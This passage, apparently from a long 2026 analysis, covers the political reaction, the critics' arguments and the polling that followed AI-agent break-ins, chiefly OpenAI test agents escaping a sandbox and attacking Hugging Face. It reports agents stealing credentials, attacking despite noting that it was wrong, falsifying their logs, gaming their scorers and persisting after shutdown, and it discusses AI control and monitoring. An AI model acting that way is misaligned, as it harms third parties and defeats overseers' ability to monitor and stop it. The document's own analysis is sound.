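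The accord has some value because an outside auditor may find problems that a company would rather not look for. The text also states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing. He cited the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

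Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Vance had said much the same in Paris in February 2025 as he did now, so the break-ins had evidently not changed his position.

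Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). This may be little more than branding, but it makes the debate harder to follow, because some people want to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and that sounds like a ban on chatbots in the government's new terms.

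On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate federal work on AI so that America keeps its lead, and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Appointing senior officials goes further than a speech, but these four already had demanding jobs, and a later president could dissolve the group as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

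Trump made the remark about guardrails in an interview with Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November. Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump said that the risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but that he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much he would accept.

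He gave a partial answer eleven days later, on 19 November, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails are voluntary promises by companies, such as those in the September accord. Saying that AI's bad elements needed management implied that the risk was real, so Trump had given up at least part of the claim that it was a hoax. On rules, he had roughly returned to his position of 13 September.

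### Bills and hearings in Congress

Members of Congress were already writing bills before September. Early that month, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban companies from developing superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and instruct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Sanders argued that company leaders publicly admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is "escaping their control". Newton thought it unclear whether the bill had much chance of passing Congress.

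On 10 September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless" and said that Americans deserved to know the details of this and other cases of models "going rogue". Starting an investigation is much easier than passing a law, because a chairman doesn't need a majority in both chambers or the president's signature. It could still be useful, because Hawley could ask how OpenAI supervised its tests, which METR's investigation did not cover.

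By mid-September, dozens of other bills to regulate or promote AI were before Congress (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Senators from both parties were also negotiating in the Commerce Committee, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of those talks. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

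Johnson joined the White House meeting on 29 September and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The president's opposition was a large part of the reason Congress didn't act. A Republican who voted for strict rules in September would have been backing something Trump had just called a hoax, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

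Hearings and new bills continued into early December, but on 30 November Amodei was still asking for a law that Congress had not passed. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

### AI in the midterm campaigns

Candidates in the elections of 3 November found data centres easier to campaign on than the risk of human extinction, because a data centre is in a particular district and people who live nearby can blame it for their electricity bills. By early October, data centres featured prominently in major races, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Trump evidently saw that data centres were a political problem. At the September meeting, he said that the executives had agreed to support local schools or help reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would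 become "very popular".

Neither party had an obvious advantage on AI. In the same AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling it, but few thought either party would handle it better. In his posts, Trump gave the parties something to disagree about by blaming Democrats for stoking the panic. Yet Hawley, a fellow Republican, was investigating the same kind of incident that had prompted the warnings.

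Democrats won sweeping victories, according to CBS News' *Sunday* (2026), a preview of the *60 Minutes* interview. This doesn't show that AI decided the election. The interview also covered the war in Iran and allegations of corruption, and voters had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy with the government. But the result may help explain Trump's softer tone five days later, when he needed to work with a Congress that would contain more Democrats. The risk may also have come to seem more real to him. The statement of 19 November fits the first explanation somewhat better, because someone newly frightened would be less likely to rule out robust regulation within two weeks.

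### Brussels, London and the Vatican

European officials already had a law to use, the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but legislators had chosen the date years earlier.

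By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month. Unlike a voluntary accord, a formal investigation could lead to a fine.

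The Commission may still lose the argument. Some lawyers say the law exempts this kind of testing as research. That exemption seems to fit OpenAI's internal research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was selling, though it was testing Sol without the usual filters when the attack happened. If the lawyers are right, the law covers a model once customers can use it but not during the tests in which these agents broke into other companies.

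The British government responded mainly through two existing bodies. The AI Security Institute published its account of the incident in its own tests, and the National Cyber Security Centre issued its November warning about attacks. Neither step required a new law. Both treated AI risk as a security matter, as the government had wanted to do since it removed "Safety" from the institute's name in 2025.

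Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a letter setting out Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, was about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It appeared in May 2026, before any of the break-ins were public, so it cannot have been a response to them. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. According to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he thought that many of the ethical principles were already known but that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

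Pope Leo was mainly concerned with who is responsible for what a machine does, and less with AI as a race or a security problem. The summer's incidents had made that question practical. When 700 agents attack a company and many of them write that they shouldn't, his approach directs attention to the people who ran the test rather than to the agents' guilt. He has no power to regulate AI, but he reaches many people who would never read an essay by a technology executive.

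### What each leader had done by December

The table separates what leaders said from what they did. An empty cell means the step was not part of the response described here.

| Who | Speech | Inquiry | Bill introduced | Law passed | Staff or money assigned | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | "Hoax", later "guardrails" | | | | Task force, 4 October | Voluntary accord signed; opposed to robust regulation |
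| Vance and Sacks | Against regulation | | | | | Same view as before the break-ins |
| Sanders and Casar | AI is escaping control | | September | | | Not passed; lapses in January |
| Senator Hawley | OpenAI was "reckless" | Reported 10 September | | | | At the stage of inquiry |
| European Commission | | Questions by mid-October | | AI Act, 2024 | | Formal investigations planned |
| British government | Warning about attacks, 24 November | AISI's account of its own tests | | | Existing agencies | Working through those agencies |
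| Pope Leo XIV | Encyclical and address | | | | | Speech only |

The only law in the table predates the incidents. American officials had made many statements and some inquiries, but the only new body was a task force whose named members all held other posts. Five months is a short time to pass a law, though, so the table doesn't show that the incidents will never lead to one.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

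On 12 November, the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco rather than wait for Congress. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

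The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Critics could dismiss those warnings as marketing in political debate, but the companies will find it awkward to do the same in court, because a lawyer who argues that the danger is remote has to explain why the chief executive keeps saying otherwise.

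The plaintiffs still have a hard case. Judges are used to deciding whether a business has harmed somebody, but the plaintiffs want one to stop a whole industry mainly because of what it might do later. The break-ins help their case a little because they are harms that have already happened, though a judge could respond by ordering better isolation of tests without halting development. The suit could also discourage some executives from giving warnings that plaintiffs might quote in court.

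### Why leaders preferred to talk about security and China

Trump answered nearly every question about AI's dangers by talking about China. On 29 September he said that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". If that is true, every safeguard has a drawback, because a precaution that takes six weeks gives a rival six weeks to gain ground. This argument holds only if China does not slow down too. Sam Altman accepted that pacing AI development would have drawbacks but wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness", and he wanted the government's help with international coordination. Trump had little interest in such coordination as long as he believed America was ahead.

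Officials can treat AI-driven attacks as a national security problem and still reject the idea that AI will kill everyone, without being hypocritical. They can count intrusions, while estimates of the risk of extinction are guesses, as even some of the people who make them say. Police and intelligence agencies also already know how to pursue criminals and foreign spies. The need to defend hospitals and power stations against AI-driven attacks is a reason to build better AI for the defenders, whereas a serious fear of extinction is a reason to slow down. A president who has tied his reputation to a boom in data centres can fully embrace the first concern, but embracing the second would badly hurt him politically.

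This position is sound if the summer's break-ins were configuration errors, because better security would then be enough. But if they showed that developers cannot reliably make agents respect limits, a more capable model could have the same fault, whichever country built it. The security approach works best against an enemy, and OpenAI's agents were not working for one. Hawley and Sanders avoided this difficulty by blaming the companies, which may be why a conservative Republican and a socialist could both take up the issue.

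During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, a measure that makes sense only if incidents are a problem for both sides of the AI race. The channel could be valuable because the victim of an autonomous attack may not know who is behind it, as Hugging Face did not at first. A government in the same position might suspect a foreign military. A week later, Trump played the agreement down, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," according to Rugaber and colleagues.

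## What did critics of the alarm say, and how were they answered?

Socialists, security engineers, technology journalists and computer scientists were among those who agreed with Trump that the September warnings were overblown, though many of these critics agreed with him about little else. Some thought the warnings were a sales pitch. Others thought that talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing, or that OpenAI had run a careless test. A few worried more about the laws a frightened public might accept than about AI.

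### Were the warnings advertising?

Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, made this case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* without accusing anyone of lying. He argued that AI costs an enormous amount to build and its business model is still speculative, so the companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI could end civilisation supports that belief, "intentional or not", because it implies that AI can also handle office work. He pointed out that the pause letter of 2023 used much the same language, and that investors had put in hundreds of billions of dollars since. Coxon had said his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replied that it could be "both alarmist and advertising".

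Other critics were blunter. Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), included the remark that the warnings hadn't hurt business. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thought stories of escaping agents impressed potential investors. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaires' campaign to profit from panic. She also linked to a post in which Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, claimed that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon had been there for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. A short stay doesn't make it more likely that he was advertising for Anthropic, especially since he left before his shares vested.

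Casey Newton had answered the marketing objection in late July, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, after Bluesky users told him that the attack on Hugging Face was a stunt. He called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for days. He took more seriously the version that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are, but he doubted that the benefit could outweigh the harm of selling a product that might attack other companies.

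The companies' conduct supports him. OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki, and Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins, only after reporters had found out. If the companies had seen these incidents as good publicity, they would probably have announced them first. Even Anthropic, which published its own findings, began looking only after OpenAI's admission had made such questions hard to avoid.

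Disclosure also led to official inquiries. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November OpenAI faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues also found it telling that OpenAI had fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. If OpenAI fired them for raising those alarms, it did not welcome warnings from its own staff.

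Boasting about its agents' skill in the attack would also have made it harder for OpenAI to explain why development continued. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking ability until the right safeguards are in place. Newton thought the attack showed such ability. That is debatable, because the policy's definition requires a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a server for software packages is not obviously one of those.

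Some of the publicity went to competitors. Frustration over the filters that had hampered Hugging Face's investigation led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open security tools. Newton regarded the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort for open models, so any marketing based on the incident came partly from firms that hadn't caused it.

The evidence from the stock market is mixed. AI stocks fell during the September alarm, but Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei's second essay, perhaps because investors liked a plan that would slow its rivals too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, claimed in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns of extinction. He may be right about the timing, but rapid progress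 in AI would produce both more warnings and more investment, even if neither caused the other.

The marketing objection is therefore weak against the break-ins and stronger against forecasts. An executive who says superintelligence is near risks little, because nobody can prove the forecast wrong for years, and the claim makes the company sound important. That is a good reason to give more weight to evidence from victims and outside investigators, but the forecast could still be true, and Serazio accepts that the risks can be real. Marcus even believes that many people inside the companies are sincere, and finds this terrifying because they carry on anyway.

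### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was suspicious of the timing of the executives' warnings and didn't think it mattered whether they were sincere. Three very rich executives announced that the real danger was almost beyond comprehension just as people across the political spectrum were starting to unite against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that people already knew about.

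Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, mostly blamed the press. He noticed that a week or two of frantic coverage had hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. He thought the more deadly problem was that the American agencies meant to protect the public no longer worked, so companies could use AI to make health care harder to get, or to undermine organised labour, without much fear of punishment. Marcus added that a decade of warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power was dangerous in itself.

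The distraction argument holds only if talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the distant future and that focus leads them to do less about the present. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found the argument "largely unsupported". Attention to one risk can increase attention to others, and concern about AI's immediate effects had not fallen as discussion of extinction grew. But the analysis relied partly on evidence that it called only suggestive, and it appeared well before the much larger wave of coverage in 2026.

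The best direct test is still the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found little sign of distraction among readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that reported the result, concluded that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. That goes too far, because the experiments didn't cover newsrooms, legislatures or funders. To study those, researchers would have to compare, for example, the numbers of news articles, committee hearings and grants on biased hiring before and after September 2026.

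Data centres, one of Lennard's main examples, were still prominent in major election races in October, weeks after the extinction story broke. This is rough evidence that the story had not displaced them. But data centres may hold public attention unusually well because they affect groups of neighbours who vote. A patient whose insurer uses a faulty algorithm has no such group to join and may never learn about the algorithm. If the extinction story did draw attention away from other harms, they were probably harms of that kind.

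If safety concerns crowded out other AI issues, the effect may also have been brief. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the conversation about AI that month, but wrote that this had seemed to happen at least once a year since the 2023 pause letter. A distraction of a few weeks matters most if legislators are deciding something else about AI at the time.

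None of this evidence weakens Bode's complaint about regulators, because it doesn't depend on how readers divide their attention. An agency without competent staff can't investigate a health insurer or inspect a laboratory. On that point, he and the people he mocks could easily be allies. He also accepts that criminals may use AI agents to attack a power grid or develop biological weapons, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

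### Bad security or bad training?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau argued that OpenAI's technical report described a "major security operational failure" and revealed little about what AI can do. He blamed the shared server that all the agents could reach. Engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes (closed-off environments for running untrusted software) for more than 30 years. Browser designers, for instance, assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox, so they add more barriers and watch for intruders. OpenAI took a model trained to break into computers and put it in a sandbox that wasn't designed to hold hostile code.

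Nguyen and colleagues based a legal argument on this view. They objected to words like "rogue" and "misaligned" because an investigator who asks why the model misbehaved may overlook the managers who set its goals and limits, which would help the company defend itself. They counted about nine weeks between OpenAI's first warning sign and the end of the experiment. Even after OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that the agents were its own, it took three days to shut down the research models and two more to stop training and running them. On 29 July it found one last copy still active. Nguyen and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had been unable to control the agents, though the nine days OpenAI took to find every copy raise some doubt about how well it controlled them.

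The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked for a position between the engineers and the people who feared a loss of control. They had set out their general view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They considered electricity and the internet normal too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They saw AI as a tool that people could and should keep under control, not as a separate species, and thought that doing so would not require drastic policies. The break-ins were an obvious challenge to this view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which runs to more than 13,000 words.

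They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how a model can be mediocre at one task and superb at another, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at something like hacking. They now thought agents might soon make large-scale attacks easy enough to require urgent action.

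Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the engineers that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but disagreed that the whole problem was 30 years old. They argued that as agents become more capable, today's methods of AI control will stop being enough unless companies invest in better ones. AI control means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do, whatever it is trying to do.

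They rejected the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They argued that people who fear one assume an endless list of things it might do, which nobody can defend against. They preferred to identify specific risks and build a defence for each. They saw hacking as the urgent one because an agent can do it without human help, and thought biological weapons and military AI needed their own defences. They also expected extra money to do more good if companies spent it on control than on alignment.

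Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals were fairly practical. Governments should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. Researchers should develop control methods for more capable agents, and somebody should turn existing methods into tools that ordinary engineering teams can use. Companies would then have to reorganise so that staff actually use those tools. OpenAI failed most plainly at this last step. Kapoor and Narayanan thought standards for how companies run themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", accepting Amodei's phrase but giving it a different emphasis.

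In November they explained why they don't want to depend on alignment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and placed it on a chart. The two axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the slow-moving institutions that limit its effects. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, and so do some of their fiercest critics, who think the main way to stay safe is to slow AI down. A second group wants only to protect existing professions and rules from AI. If someone says AI will cure nearly all diseases, this group correctly replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether trials could safely be made faster.

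They favoured a wide range of safety defences, including alignment. They wrote that the most neglected was resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expected very capable models to remain widely available, and one company can't align a model that a criminal has downloaded from somewhere else. The autumn's attacks illustrated this problem, since some of them used cheap open models.

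They also doubted that AI was about to take over its own development. They saw a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it had improved very fast, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that AI can speed up AI research by working on well-defined problems.

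People who thought the incidents revealed an alignment problem could accept nearly everything the engineers said about the sandbox. Poor isolation explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why they attacked a company afterward. Many of the agents joined the attack after writing that they shouldn't. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, wrote that later research had shown the agents weren't cheating or hacking, only following a logical path that nobody had blocked. But the record shows that the agents stole credentials and tried to fool the software scoring them.

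The cause matters because isolation works better for tests than for products. Customers want an agent to read messages, use passwords and change files, which it can't do in isolation. Control methods can still restrict and monitor such an agent, but monitoring depends on records, and some of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify theirs. Newton thought work on alignment was falling behind the models' abilities. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Ritika Verma (2026) thought detection had not kept pace either.

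Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for their own theory also has a weakness, since it covers only incidents that somebody noticed. They had long expected AI's dangers to appear gradually, and they saw the summer's incidents as support because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Yet Anthropic needed eight months and a second search to find its January break-in, and two of its victims never noticed theirs.

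The evidence therefore supports the security explanation for this particular attack but gives less reason to trust security alone with more capable agents. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were only "cautiously optimistic" about control, largely accept that. They disagree with alignment researchers mostly about where additional money should go. The incidents don't settle that question or who should pay for the damage. Newton argued that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if the dog ignored a command.

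### A new Covid panic?

Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", compares alarm about AI to alarm about Covid. The comparison appeals to people who think governments used fear of the virus to take powers over ordinary life that they should not have had, and who expect fear of AI to be used in the same way. If they are right, the alarm benefits people who want more power over the public, whether or not those people believe in the danger.

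Lind's argument was mainly legal. He thought existing laws, with some changes, could deal with any threat from AI. He was struck that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and fought the big technology companies, had reached similar conclusions, and he agreed with both. Trump wrote on 19 September that the government could look for "BAD" using the existing courts. Khan wrote that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Lind saw no sense in a single law for all AI, because "there is no 'one' AI", only tools that people use for different things in medicine, commerce or defence.

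The linguist Emily Bender (2026) had made a related point in January, from a very different political direction. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing device since researchers put it in a grant proposal in 1955. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and write text have little in common, but the term now covers them all.

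Lind and Bender are right that a law about "AI" in general would cover too much. But the break-ins involved a fairly specific kind of system, the general-purpose model, and companies sell the same model to hospitals, banks and armies. If each sector's regulator looked only at its own uses, nobody would be responsible for the model itself or for what it does before anyone buys it. The European Union's AI Act partly avoids this problem by treating general-purpose models as a separate category, though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests.

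Existing law also works mostly after somebody has complained, and the victims of a break-in can't sue over something they haven't noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan favoured liability too, but thought policymakers still had to clarify who is liable for an agent. Laws also need someone to enforce them, and Lind's confidence in existing law is hard to reconcile with Bode's belief that the regulators no longer function. The many inquiries into OpenAI suggest that Bode exaggerated, though none had yet shown that Lind's confidence was justified.

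The comparison with Covid is weakest on power. Pandemic rules restricted where ordinary people could go and whether they could open their shops, while most of the 2026 proposals would restrict a handful of very large companies. The worry about power has some basis, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce unless governments monitored who was buying and using large numbers of chips. But by early December the United States had not passed any new law in response to the incidents.

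Lind was just as sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, noting that self-regulation had mostly succeeded in industries that could do the public little serious harm. Four days after his article appeared, Trump chose self-regulation. Lind's warning about haste is sensible advice for anyone drafting a bill, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

### Too weak to fear, or dangerous in human hands?

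Critics of the alarm also contradicted each other. It is hard to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was both a humiliating case of negligence and brilliant advertising. In February, months before the break-ins became public, *The left is missing out on AI* (Dan Kagan-Kans, 2026) had accused the American left of treating AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. The critics disagreed most deeply about how capable AI is.

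The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thought people overestimated AI. He argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied that he needed to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level.

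Alexander also reminded Pinker of their 2022 argument about models that could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker had doubted that larger models would get past such failures. GPT-4 soon did, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Alexander was clearly right that AI would keep improving. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because even a brilliant system may have to wait for slow physical tests. This limits how fast AI could become dangerous, but it doesn't rule out the danger.

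Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, made a more philosophical version of the argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), written with Nobel Suhendra. Archer described language models as "plot extenders" that continue a story but can't step back and consider whether it has become absurd. On this view, the break-ins showed the limits of AI's intelligence. That may be a fair description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it fits less well with the few that called the attack unethical and stopped. It also offers little reassurance, because an agent that can't question a bad plan may be more dangerous than one that can.

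Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was reassured by almost the opposite belief, that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. He also thought people could use other powerful AIs to fight back if he was wrong. The behaviour of the agents at OpenAI is evidence against the first part of his argument, because many of them recognised that the attack was wrong and took part anyway. Franzen did fear that people would use AI to oppress and kill other people, much as Bode did. Both men would presumably want strong defences against an AI that does exactly what its owner asks.

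Of the critics, Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, agreed most with the people he was criticising. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, had predicted in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from a malevolent machine. He thought it plausible that agents would hack their way out of containment, because agents had already done so. He objected to the science fiction that newspapers added afterwards, such as a rogue AI designing a supervirus, because it frightened readers without showing legislators what to do.

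The education writer Audrey Watters (2026) found even the word "normal" too generous, and in November she rejected Kapoor and Narayanan's label altogether in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Marcus wanted a convincing account of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would actually kill everyone, which neither the warnings nor the break-ins had supplied. He had looked for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found that part of the book weak. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% doesn't answer him, because it gives the odds of an outcome without describing the steps that lead to it.

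## Did public opinion change, or only public attention?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Many of them had probably felt that way for a year or more. The national figures hardly changed on the two questions easiest to compare before and after the break-ins, though liberals and Democrats seem to have grown more worried. Attention to AI clearly jumped that month, but there is little evidence on how long the increase lasted.

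### Opinion before the break-ins

Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021. Excitement had fallen in every age group.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar mood in its yearly survey with Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, largely reversing a decline from 40% in 2023. Young adults were the exception because their more negative view was new. Among people under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

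In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% overstates how much the two surveys differ, because Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac's interviewers read out only two answers, so people in the middle had to pick a side or decline to answer.

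The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania has the best evidence on the months just before the break-ins, because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. In February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Between 16 June and 19 July, 39% did, a difference well within sampling error. Americans had turned against AI over the previous year, but by early summer their overall view seems to have stopped getting worse.

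### The autumn polls

Pollsters responded to September's warnings within about four weeks, with new results on AI from Politico, CBS News, YouGov, Quinnipiac and the AP-NORC Center.

Politico asked about the odds that AI would lead to human extinction, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* highlighted a figure of 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. This headline goes too far, because a person can rate a risk as moderate without being terrified of it, and "now" implies that an earlier figure was lower. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose words for their feelings about AI, and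 more picked "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism, though people still hoped for scientific advances. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University released its poll results on 30 September, under the title it had used in March. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what American AI companies should do next, 47% said they should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Independent safety standards for the companies had the support of 86%, even if the standards delayed progress.

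The Associated Press reported that about eight in ten adults in the early October AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China, which was the president's main argument against slowing down.

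The worry extended beyond the United States. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to the same week of warnings.

The table sets the autumn's questions about survival beside some earlier ones.

| When | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Yahoo News and YouGov |
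| December 2025 | Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 77% | YouGov |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Extinction by AI is likely | About a quarter | The Argument |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds | The Express Tribune |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

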